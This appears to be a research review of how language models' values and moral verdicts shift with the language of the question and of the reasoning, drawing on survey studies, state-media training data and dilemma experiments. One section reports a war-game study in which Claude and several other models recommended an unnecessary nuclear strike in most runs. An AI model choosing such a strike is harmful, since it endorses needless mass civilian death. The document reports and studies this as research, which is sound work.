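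The norm explanation carries over better to models, because it does not have to involve feelings. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* (2026) suggests that part of what changes for people is "which reasons and norms are readily available" in the language they are using. A model that has read far more English than Swahili might apply a rule less reliably in Swahili. It would then be more likely to push the man in Swahili, but no more likely to pull the switch. This need not happen, because a model could learn a norm in English and represent it in a way that all its languages share. But models sometimes fail to recall a fact when the question is in a different script from the one they learned it in, and the same might happen with norms.

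If a model judges a case differently in Hindi, it could be applying its norms less reliably in that language, or it could have learned other norms from the people who wrote its Hindi texts. The second explanation hardly applies to a bilingual person, who has had one upbringing.

The human experiments offer a way to tell these explanations apart. Costa and colleagues tested Spanish and English each as a native and as a foreign language, and researchers could do something similar with two models, one trained mostly on English and the other mostly on Hindi. If each model approves of breaking a rule more often in the language it was trained on less, the amount of training text is probably the cause. If both give the same distinctive answers in Hindi, the cause is more likely the content of the Hindi texts. The four versions of each CNI dilemma could also show whether a model that approves of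 more sacrifices in Hindi gives less weight to the rule or is just more inclined to answer yes.

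## Do models express different values in different languages?

Models express different values in different languages, but some kinds of values vary more than others. Claude's manner changes with the language of the conversation. Many models also give different opinions about work, family and governments when the language of the question changes, while their opinions on sexism and gay rights stay nearly the same. When the language changes an answer, the new answer is often no closer to what speakers of that language think.

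### Manner in real conversations

Anthropic's July 2026 study of Claude's manner covers 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task. The sample has about 5,000 conversations for each of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. Earlier work had identified 3,307 values in Claude's answers. The researchers grouped these into 339 broader values, and Claude marked each one as present or absent in every conversation.

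They then looked for values that tend to occur together. Warm answers were often encouraging and less often rigorous, so one axis runs from warmth to rigour. Another runs from deference (accommodating what the person wants) to caution about possible harm, and a third from depth to brevity. The last runs from candour, which includes openness about uncertainty, to execution (giving a polished and confident result).

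People may use Claude for different things in Hindi and in Russian, which would make its answers differ even if the language itself had no effect. The researchers therefore controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The table shows which languages were closest to each end of an axis.

| Axis | Furthest one way | Furthest the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Warmth: Hindi and Arabic | Rigour: English and Russian |
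| Candour or execution | Candour: Dutch | Execution: Indonesian |
| Deference or caution | Deference: Arabic | Caution: English |
| Depth or brevity | Depth: English | Brevity: Arabic |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on the first two axes and least on the last two. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude more often used polite language and humour and praised people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

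For a sense of scale, when Anthropic compared the three models, Opus 4.7 was on average 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference. If conversations follow a bell curve along this axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time. Anthropic calls the differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations. For languages, its article describes the direction and ranking of the shifts.

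The four axes capture only 15 per cent of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so languages may differ in many ways that the axes miss. Claude also did the labelling. If it labels an ordinary Arabic courtesy as warmth, Arabic answers will look warmer even if they judge a business plan no more favourably. More frequent praise for people's work is harder to explain as etiquette.

People who write to Claude in Arabic may also differ from those who write in Dutch in age, profession or other ways that the controls do not cover. A cleaner test would be to give a model the same request in several languages.

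### The same questions in several languages

Researchers have tested this for years, usually with survey questions. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models such as Llama 2 expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could express different ones when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reviews studies from the same period that used moral dilemmas, and reports that GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 resolved them with different biases across six languages. The biases were strongest in lower-resource languages.

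Another 2024 study used the Defining Issues Test, which asks people to rank the considerations that matter most in a dilemma. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies in which larger and newer models answered more consistently across languages. Some of the early variation may therefore have come from the models' weak language skills.

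Labat and colleagues tested how much variation remains in models that answer fairly consistently. They took their questions from the European Values Study, a large survey that human translators had already put into all eight languages tested, from Czech to Spanish. Of more than 30 open models, only seven were consistent enough for the full set of 24 questions. For each model, the researchers measured how much the language of a question says about the answer:

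information from the language = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty once the language is known

The result would be 0 bits if a model gave the same mix of answers in every language. It would be about 1.58 bits if the language completely determined the answer and the model agreed, disagreed and stayed neutral equally often overall. The seven models averaged between 0.19 and 0.35 bits.

The order of the answer options carried about as much information as language did, between 0.21 and 0.26 bits. Some of this was probably chance, because each question had 120 possible orders with only 48 answers for each, compared with 720 for each language. On a measure that adjusts for the number of orders and languages, language mattered more than order in all seven models. Trivial changes, such as labelling the options with numbers instead of letters, carried almost no information. Language therefore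 has a real effect, but not one much larger than shuffling the options.

Answers varied most between languages on whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents, whether work should come before spare time, and whether having children is a duty to society. On work and spare time, Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent answer was to agree in two languages, disagree in three and stay neutral in the other three.

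On other questions, the language hardly mattered. All seven models, in all eight languages, most often rejected favouring men over women for jobs. They also agreed that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples, except for one model that was neutral in one language.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compares English with Chinese, which differ more from each other than most European languages do. It scores models on Geert Hofstede's dimensions, a set of scales for comparing national cultures. Changing the language significantly changed the long-term orientation scores of both GPT and DeepSeek, as well as GPT's score on avoiding uncertainty and DeepSeek's score on accepting unequal power. Most other comparisons showed no significant difference, which can mean that a model answers similarly in both languages or that its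 answers vary too much for the test to detect a difference.

### Liberal answers in every language

In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), the journalist Kelsey Piper looked for differences that a user would notice. Piper prepared 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries. Some came straight from the survey and others were requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language.

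Most answers were liberal and secular in every language. In both Hindi and English, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. When a parent wrote that their son had come out as gay and that they did not "believe in that", ChatGPT's advice in every language was to listen without judgment. All three models told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault.

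The clearest exception was a question from a user who wanted to attend a protest against new labour laws, which their sister thought was too dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister. In Chinese, it also reliably suggested safer alternatives, such as lawful petitions. ChatGPT did not do this in Chinese, so the language alone does not explain the difference.

Larger surveys also find that models vary little across languages on the subjects that divide people most. *LLMs and Cultural Values* measures variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Between countries, people's answers varied by 0.59 on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 0.45 on abortion. When the study asked ten models to answer as a human and changed only the language, their answers varied by 0.10 and 0.07. The averages over all the World Values Survey questions were much closer, at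 0.21 for people and 0.16 for models, so models do not vary less than people on everything.

Post-training is one explanation for this uneven pattern. Developers commonly tune models to be harmless, and their guidelines for human raters often cover discrimination and damage to the environment. Labat and colleagues point out that the models agreed across languages on these same subjects. Few such guidelines would cover whether work should come before leisure. If preference tuning in English shifts a model's opinions in all its languages, it would produce agreement on the subjects it covers and leave opinions on other subjects as they were after pretraining.

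The same pattern could arise without post-training if liberal views on these subjects dominate the modern text that models learn from. Comparing models before and after tuning could help distinguish the two explanations, but all seven models consistent enough for the full test had already been tuned. Piper also noticed that Claude reasoned in English before answering in another language, which may explain part of the uniformity.

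### The language or the user's country?

A user who asks a question in Hindi is probably from India. A model might answer differently because it has adapted to the person it assumes is asking, rather than because its values are different in Hindi. People do this too, for example when they choose gentler words for a relative than for a colleague.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of the user's country in a test of individualism, the tendency to put personal choice ahead of the group. The researchers gave three models the same prompts in English and in a user's native language, with and without a statement of the user's country. When both versions state the country, the native language reveals little more about where the user lives, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the language itself.

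Claude's answers were slightly less individualist in the native language than in English with the same country stated, by an average of 0.14 points. Gemini's answers were more individualist in the native language. If models simply picked up the values expressed in the Arabic texts they were trained on, for example, both models' answers should have shifted in the same direction.

Stating the user's country had a much larger effect than changing the language. It made all three models less individualist, by 0.55 to 1.21 standard deviations. A developer who wants Claude to give the same advice in every language would need to examine the effects of both language and stated country, because a user who writes in English can still mention living in Cairo.

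### How government text affects opinions

Opinions about governments provide the best evidence that pretraining text causes models to answer differently in different languages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces text from the Chinese state into training data and then into models' answers.

Researchers compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with newspaper articles printed from government scripts and news from an official app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with these articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents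 came from known government or news sites, so filtering out those sites would have left most of the copied text in place.

Companies do not publish their models' training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models' output. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated news. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

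To test whether such text changes a model's opinions, they continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. Each copy then went through standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

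The model's answers could change substantially. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

The slant in this experiment survived post-training in English, so English tuning does not automatically erase opinions that a model picked up in another language. The slant also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese than Japanese does.

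In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers warn that their experiment probably exaggerates the influence of state media on commercial models, because a model is more affected by text it was trained on recently. It is also unclear how much of the slant is due to the state. Chinese web text without the scripted articles had some effect too, perhaps because censorship had removed criticism from it or because people tend to write favourably about their own country.

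Commercial models show the pattern that the experiment predicts. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about Chinese politics. In each pair, one answer responded to a Chinese prompt and the other to an English prompt, but both were shown in the same language, without labels identifying the prompt's language. In 75.3 per cent of comparisons, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50 per cent, so Chinese prompts do not make answers more positive in general.

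In a larger test judged by a model, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. OpenAI's larger model also showed a stronger slant than its smaller one. Greater capability evidently does not remove the difference, and a larger model may absorb more from its Chinese training texts. The result also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

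Waight and colleagues looked beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers. They asked about each country's politics in English and in its own language. Where the press is less free, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than the English ones did. Where the press is freest, they were similar to the English answers or slightly more critical.

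This comparison shows only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. But those differences would also have to explain the Chinese results, including the experiment. The models in the *Nature* paper are also old, but Good Authority reports that the pattern was still there when the researchers repeated the international comparison with GPT-5.5.

### Do the answers match the speakers' own values?

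For most subjects, models' answers in a language only weakly resemble the opinions of the people who speak it. The resemblance might be stronger if models learned values from each language's texts.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* asked models, in eleven languages, 63 questions from the World Values Survey and a survey by Hofstede. For each question, it compared the models' answers in different languages with the average answers of people in the matching countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models' answers rose and fell from language to language exactly as people's answers do from country to country, and 0 would mean no relationship. The table shows the average correlations for three kinds of prompt.

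| Prompt | World Values Survey questions | Hofstede's dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| In the local language, asking for a human's answer | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| In the local language, naming the culture | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| In English, naming the culture | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Changing the prompt's language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a culture did, but mostly in ways unrelated to how people's answers differ. Models apparently contain some information about how Egyptians or Russians answer surveys, and an English prompt that names the culture elicits it better than a prompt in Arabic or Russian.

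The match was closer than average on some questions. With only the language changed, the correlation was 0.55 for the importance of religion and 0.62 for whether casual sex is justifiable. On homosexuality, the models' answers moved very little, but among those that did move, the correlation was 0.50. For the importance of politics, it was −0.14, so the answers had a slight tendency to move in the wrong direction.

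A model's answers could follow the differences between countries and still be far from people's answers in all of them, so the study also compares whole sets of answers to 23 questions. When the models answered in Chinese, their answers had an average correlation of 0.38 with Chinese people's answers and 0.81 with Germans' answers. In Arabic, the figures were 0.26 for Egyptians and 0.69 for Germans. In every language, the models' answers were closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States or Japan.

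Naming a culture in the prompt sometimes brought the answers closer to that culture's. Requesting an Egyptian's answers in English raised the correlation with Egyptians to 0.48, above the 0.39 with Germans. But requesting a Chinese person's answers still produced a correlation of only 0.43 with Chinese people, compared with 0.75 with Germans.

Models made in China might do better in Chinese. Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. They used a questionnaire about moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They compared each model's pattern of answers with the patterns of thousands of individual people, using a similarity score from −1 to 1.

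All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both sets of questions. On the World Values Survey questions, their average similarity to Chinese people was 0.30 lower than to Americans, even though Chinese people were compared with the models' answers in Chinese and Americans with their answers in English. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models from Chinese companies.

A few topics account for much of the gap. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. On the other questionnaire, the models and the Americans gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, while the Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness pushes models towards the American pattern, because avoiding harm is nearly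 the same as care. They also suspect that the large share of English in the training data contributes, along with the practice of training one company's models on another's output.

This result is compatible with the *Nature* findings, in which asking in Chinese produced answers that clearly favoured the Chinese government, because the two studies covered different topics. State media publish a great deal about the Communist Party in nearly uniform wording. Ordinary users have little reason to discuss the party's central committee, but they have many reasons to discuss divorce and do so from many points of view. A government can therefore strongly influence what models write about politics in its language without the models adopting its citizens' views on family life.

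Results for European languages are mixed. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked six models to imagine a survey of random people and write their replies. The prompt didn't say where the people lived. Another model then classified each reply as for or against the topic. When the prompt was in Dutch, five of the six models matched American views better than Dutch views. Three models matched American views better than local ones in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

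Models that were better at a language did not reliably match its speakers' values more closely. Among Google's Gemma models, those that scored higher on tests of a language matched its speakers better in all four languages, but among OpenAI's models, higher scores in Dutch went with a worse match. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill in a language to represent the culture at all, and that beyond this level, further skill helps less than other parts of its training.

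None of this shows that models should agree with the majority in each country. Piper, for example, would not want a model to become sexist to match local opinion.

### How the measurements can mislead

Much of the apparent difference between languages can be noise. When asked to choose the qualities that children most need, ChatGPT listed good manners first in Chinese and tolerance and respect first in English. But DeepSeek consistently put tolerance and respect first when asked in Chinese. Piper took this as a warning against using culture to explain differences that are often random.

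Noise can also hide a real match between a model and a population. Rystrøm and colleagues checked how well a model's answers to a set of topics correlated with its own answers when they asked again. Repeated samples of people from the same country gave correlations between 0.66 and 0.84, while the models' were lower, especially outside English. A standard result in statistics gives the highest correlation that one can expect between two noisy measurements:

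highest expected correlation = √(consistency of the model × consistency of the people)

If a model's consistency were 0.4 and the people's 0.8, the highest expected correlation would be about 0.57, even if their underlying values matched perfectly. A model that answers more erratically in Danish than in English will therefore seem to represent Danes badly. In this study, a model's consistency was a better predictor of how well it matched people than its language skills were. The best matches were only about 0.4, so noise probably explains part of the poor fit in such studies.

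Refusals create a different problem, because they remove answers unevenly. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that GPT-4, asked to answer as a human, gave a usable reply to 91 per cent of the questions in English but only 36 per cent in Persian. GPT-3.5 always gave a usable reply in Hindi but only 38 per cent of the time in Russian. Averages from such data are based on different sets of replies in each language. Newer models from several companies answered nearly everything in that study, but other tests still found refusals. In Piper's test, models often declined borderline questions in English and French that they answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, five of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 4, refused some questions in all 20 attempts when the prompt gave them no nationality.

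A model may also answer sometimes as a human and sometimes as an AI. When asked how important leisure is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining in the second case that an AI needs no leisure. If a model answers as an AI more often in one language than in another, its average answers in the two languages will differ even if its opinion about leisure is the same. For this reason, *LLMs and Cultural Values* compares models with people using only prompts that ask for a human's answer, although most earlier studies had used prompts that did not ask for one.

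The way researchers collect answers also affects the results. Labat and colleagues recorded the option whose letter or number had the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. This makes it possible to test thousands of versions of a question. But research cited in *LLMs and Cultural Values* found that for some models, this method disagreed with the model's written answer more than half the time. The differences between languages that Labat and colleagues measured might therefore not all appear in a conversation.

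Translation errors are the hardest problem to rule out. Researchers could find mistranslated mathematics problems by checking those that strong models got wrong. They cannot do this with survey questions about values, which have no correct answers, so a translation that makes "duty" sound stricter in German than in French would look like a difference in values. Human translators reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because languages often lack exact equivalents for such words.

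But translation is unlikely to explain all the differences. Waight and colleagues asked Llama 2 the same Chinese questions before and after its extra training, so any flaws in the wording were the same both times. A mistranslated survey question should also affect most models in a similar way, but Labat and colleagues found that models often differed in how their answers to the same question varied by language. Llama-3.1-70B most often agreed in all eight languages that children have a duty to care for ailing parents, while Qwen2.5-32B most often agreed in three and was most often neutral in the other five.

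## Do moral verdicts change with the language of the question or the language of the reasoning?

A model's moral verdict can change with either the language of the question or the language the model reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) varied the two separately in nine models. The reasoning language had about twice as much effect as the question language on how severely the models judged people. Some of the reasoning language's effect probably came from the way the researchers told the models which language to reason in.

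### Why an English test and a Chinese test are not enough

Models' moral verdicts can differ between languages, as Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024). But if a model reads and reasons in English in one test and in Chinese in the other, any difference in its verdicts could come from the language of the question, the language of the reasoning, or both.

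In one dilemma that Li and colleagues used, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend financially unless she first takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been dating for six months. A model condemned the parents when the dilemma and its reasoning were both in English, and sided with them when both were in Chinese. The Chinese wording might have made the parents sound more reasonable, or the model might have applied different norms when it reasoned in Chinese.

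Giving the model the dilemma in one language and having it reason in the other can distinguish these explanations. In this case, the verdict followed the reasoning language. The model sided with the parents when it read the dilemma in English but reasoned in Chinese, and condemned them when it read the dilemma in Chinese but reasoned in English.

### Measuring the two effects

The researchers repeated this comparison with 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test of moral judgment and 847 from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models translated each set into the other language. Thirteen models judged the dilemmas, but only nine completed all four conditions, because two did not reason in Chinese when told to and two do not write a separate chain of thought.

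The table shows how often one of the nine, Baidu's Ernie-4.5-21B, condemned the writers of the Reddit dilemmas.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

The effect of the reasoning language is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of the input language is the average difference between the rows. Both ignore the direction of the change:

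reasoning effect = (|33.7 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 57.4|) ÷ 2 ≈ 23.9 points

input effect = (|57.4 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 33.7|) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.7 points

Ernie was an extreme case. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas and 6.9 on the Chinese ones. The average input effect was smaller, at 3.5 and 3.3 points respectively. For Claude Sonnet 4, both effects were below 3 points on the Reddit dilemmas.

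The exact ratio is uncertain, but the language of the reasoning has a larger effect than the language of the question. Averaging the percentages that the paper lists for each model gives an effect of 11.3 points for the reasoning language and 7.2 for the question language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones.

In some models, mixing the languages seems to have made the verdicts harsher. Grok-4 condemned 34.4 per cent of the Reddit writers when the dilemma and the reasoning were both in English and 28.8 per cent when both were in Chinese, but 53.6 and 48.4 per cent in the two mixed conditions. GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were also harshest when the languages were mixed. In these models, Chinese reasoning led to lenient verdicts only when the dilemma was also in Chinese.

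The averages also hide many changes in individual verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing only the input language reversed about 18 per cent of a model's verdicts, as did changing only the reasoning language. The input language had little overall effect because its reversals went in both directions and largely cancelled out. When the reasoning changed from English to Chinese, 68 per cent of the reversals went from condemning the writer to excusing them.

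A person who asks about one dilemma gets one verdict, so for that person the language of the question and the language of the reasoning matter about equally. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the language of the question reversed 17.1 per cent of Claude's verdicts, while changing the language of the reasoning reversed 10.1 per cent. Some of these reversals might have happened with any change to the prompt, since reordering the options can change a model's answers to survey questions.

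### Different priorities, or the same priorities applied more leniently?

To find out what changes in the models' judgments, Li and colleagues used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. Their version has six: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Five models scored every dilemma on each foundation, from +2 if it was the main principle guiding the writer to −2 if the writer acted against it. The researchers took the median score and fitted an equation to each model's verdicts in each condition:

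ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + sum of (weight of each foundation × the dilemma's score on it)

Here p is the probability that the model condemns the writer. If reasoning in Chinese made loyalty matter more in a model's verdicts, the weight for loyalty should change relative to the others. If it made the model more lenient about everything, the baseline should fall and the weights should stay in roughly the same order.

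The results mostly fit general leniency. The weights ranked similarly in the all-English and all-Chinese conditions (average rank correlation 0.88), but the baseline changed more with the reasoning language than with the input language. For dilemmas in English, Ernie's baseline alone corresponds to a 55 per cent chance of condemning the writer when the model reasoned in English and 33 per cent when it reasoned in Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their priorities but apply them less strictly.

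Their examples give a different impression. In the paternity case, they say the English reasoning stressed equality, because the parents were using their power unfairly, while the Chinese reasoning stressed loyalty to the family line. In another case, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who moved in with her after losing their home to medical debts, not to shower together. The all-English verdict was that she had imposed a needless restriction on guests under great stress, while the all-Chinese verdict was that homeowners may set basic rules. But the researchers chose this case and two others because the verdict had reversed and the foundation scores had shifted a lot, so such cases may be rare.

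The scores are also rough. Two of the researchers scored 40 difficult cases, and their average was within one point of the models' median for 78 to 93 per cent of the cases, depending on the foundation. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale. The rank correlation between the researchers' scores and the models' was 0.65 for care but −0.27 for equality. The finding about general leniency depends less on these scores than any claim that equality gave way to loyalty does.

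### Did the instruction create a persona?

To make a model reason in Chinese, the researchers told it, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." The model may have taken this as a request to answer as a Chinese person would. In its verdict on the shower case, it mentioned awkwardness in "Chinese family culture", although nothing in the story indicates that the family is Chinese.

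Li and colleagues tested this objection with three models and 30 dilemmas. They replaced the persona with an instruction to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. The persona had reversed 50.0 per cent of Ernie's verdicts relative to a standard English prompt, and the new instruction reversed 36.7 per cent. The figures were 28.6 and 25.0 per cent for Qwen, and 11.5 and 7.7 per cent for Claude. The effect therefore did not depend entirely on the persona, but the test was so small that the reductions for Qwen and Claude each amount to a single dilemma.

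Not all the models followed the instruction about which language to reason in. Told to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the dilemmas, Ernie did so only 37 per cent of the time on the Reddit set and never on the Chinese set. Yet on the Chinese set it condemned 43.6 per cent of the writers when told to reason in English and 31.5 per cent when told to reason in Chinese, so the instruction itself must have affected its verdicts. Among the six models that nearly always complied, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect 3.5. These are probably better estimates than the averages for all nine, though they may still include some effect of the persona.

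*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a war game. A nuclear strike was unnecessary because the country was certain to win without one and its opponent could not retaliate. The prompt gave the model no persona and did not mention civilians or ethics. It told the model only which language to use for its analysis.

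When the prompt and the reasoning were both in English, the model launched a strike in 93 per cent of 30 runs. Changing only the reasoning to Japanese reduced this to 37 per cent. Changing only the prompt to Japanese reduced it to 80 per cent, which was not a statistically significant drop. Changing both reduced it to 7 per cent. By the formula that Li and colleagues used, the reasoning effect was 64.5 percentage points and the input effect was 21.5.

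This is good evidence that the reasoning language can matter without an assigned identity, although asking for analysis in Japanese may still suggest a Japanese reader. The evidence comes from one model in one scenario, and the instruction about reasoning had a large effect itself, since without it the same model launched in only 40 per cent of runs in English. Five of the nine models in the wider study launched in most runs whatever the language of the prompt, so they showed little restraint that a change of language could strengthen.

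Researchers can also set the reasoning language without instructing the model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) starts the chain of thought with a phrase in the chosen language, and the models mostly continue in that language. Repeating the moral dilemmas this way would remove most of the persona problem.

The direction of the effect may depend on the language and the task. Reasoning in Chinese made many models more forgiving of people in everyday conflicts, while reasoning in Japanese made Claude less willing to kill. Li and colleagues tested only one pair of languages, so their results don't show whether other languages would also make models more lenient than English does. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages and reports that models were consistently most permissive in Hindi.

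### Could translation explain the difference?

Translation errors could distort the input effect, but they cannot easily explain the reasoning effect, because the text of the dilemma stays the same when only the reasoning language changes. Li and colleagues checked for such errors by retranslating the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate and repeating the experiment on eight of the models. The reasoning effect was 7.8 points and the input effect was 3.4, close to the original results.

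A fluent translation can still alter a story. The researchers had asked for natural, colloquial Chinese with cultural adaptation where appropriate, and one translation replaced YouTube with Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform. A model might then treat the story as set in China and judge it by local customs. A resulting change in the verdict would count as an effect of the input language, even though the facts had changed too. *MET* (2026) notes that literal translation also has a drawback, because details specific to one culture may not make sense in another.

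### Does the written reasoning produce the verdict?

Controlling the language of a model's chain of thought does not control the computation behind it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for signs that the written reasoning affects the verdict. They compared 13,017 pairs of answers to the same dilemma, one with English reasoning and one with Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19.3 per cent of all pairs, but in only 2.9 per cent of those where both the reasoning and the final explanations were closest in meaning. They conclude that the content of the reasoning contributes to the verdict but does not fully determine it.

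The drop to 2.9 per cent overstates the role of the reasoning. A model writes its final explanation to justify its verdict, so similar explanations nearly always come with the same verdict. Among the pairs with the most similar chains of thought, regardless of how similar their explanations were, the verdicts still differed 14.5 per cent of the time.

The length of the reasoning may also matter. The Chinese chains of thought had about a quarter as many characters as the English ones. Chinese needs fewer characters to say the same thing, but the models may also have deliberated less in Chinese. Shorter reasoning tended to accompany lenient verdicts.

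In the war game, Claude's written reasoning was closely related to its decision. When Touchent gave no instruction about reasoning, Claude used moral terms such as "moral cost" or "civilians" in 80 per cent of the Japanese runs and 43 per cent of the English ones. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs with moral terms and in 11 of the 17 without. Using moral terms may have led Claude to hold back, or it may already have been inclined to hold back and used them to explain why.

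A stronger test would swap chains of thought between languages, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues did with mathematics problems. A researcher could give a model a dilemma in English along with an English translation of its own Chinese reasoning. If the model then reached the verdict it had given in Chinese, the content of the reasoning would be enough to change its judgment.

### Do verdicts change without a change in moral outlook?

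Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue in *One Model, Many Morals* that language changes a model's judgments without making the moral ideas behind them more local, a conclusion similar to the one about general leniency but based on more languages. They gave 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On questions translated from English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones 18 per cent of the time and from their Chinese ones 21 per cent.

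Verdicts probably differ between languages partly because the models are less competent in some of them. Farid and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1 on how well their answers matched human judgments. On a set that native speakers had judged in each language, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Random guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5. On one set of questions about well-being, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.88 in English and 0.16 in Russian. A score that far below chance suggests that the model mixed up the answer labels or gave unusable answers, which would make the score weak evidence about its morals.

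The researchers used another model to classify Qwen3.5-27B's explanations by ethical theory. Utilitarianism was the most prominent theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. But many prompts named a theory to apply. One Hindi prompt, for example, told the model it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. If the prompts in all six languages name the same theories, similar explanations are weak evidence that the model would choose those theories on its own.

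The models' decisions also had little connection with the values of the people who had judged the dilemmas. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of those people's moral foundations significantly predicted the models' choices. But the study had only 194 dilemmas per language, so it could easily have missed a modest connection.

Farid and colleagues then searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for the sources of its reasoning. They used OLMoTrace, which finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training text. About 3 per cent of the English answers matched, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Among the matching documents that came from web pages, about 97 per cent of those for English answers were in English and 89 per cent of those for Chinese answers were in Chinese. They infer that the model forms similar moral abstractions from different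 texts in each language.

The low overlap is good evidence that the model was not copying memorised verdicts, especially since only about 1 per cent of the matched text was in the part of the answer that gave the decision. It is much weaker evidence about where the model's values came from, because a model can learn an attitude from thousands of documents without repeating a sentence from any of them, and a matching phrase need not have influenced the verdict. Frequent matches for the Chinese answers included pages from essay-writing services and a site about the video-game industry. In addition, the evidence for similar reasoning comes from Qwen, while the tracing was done on OLMo, which was trained mostly on English.

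The claim that moral ideas stay the same while verdicts change is therefore plausible but unproven. It agrees with the stable order of priorities that Li and colleagues found, but both studies sort moral thinking into very broad categories. Two answers that both appeal to authority can still disagree about how far a host may restrict her guests. Farid and colleagues also changed the input and reasoning languages together, so their results cannot show which one changed the verdicts.

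### What this means for separating values from reasoning

If the reasoning language can change a verdict, a model's values are not fully settled before it starts to reason. Part of the difference between languages may arise during the reasoning, when the model writes a phrase such as "moral cost" and so introduces a consideration that was not in the question. Two models could then represent a dilemma the same way in the shared middle layers and still reach different verdicts because one reasoned in Japanese and the other in English.

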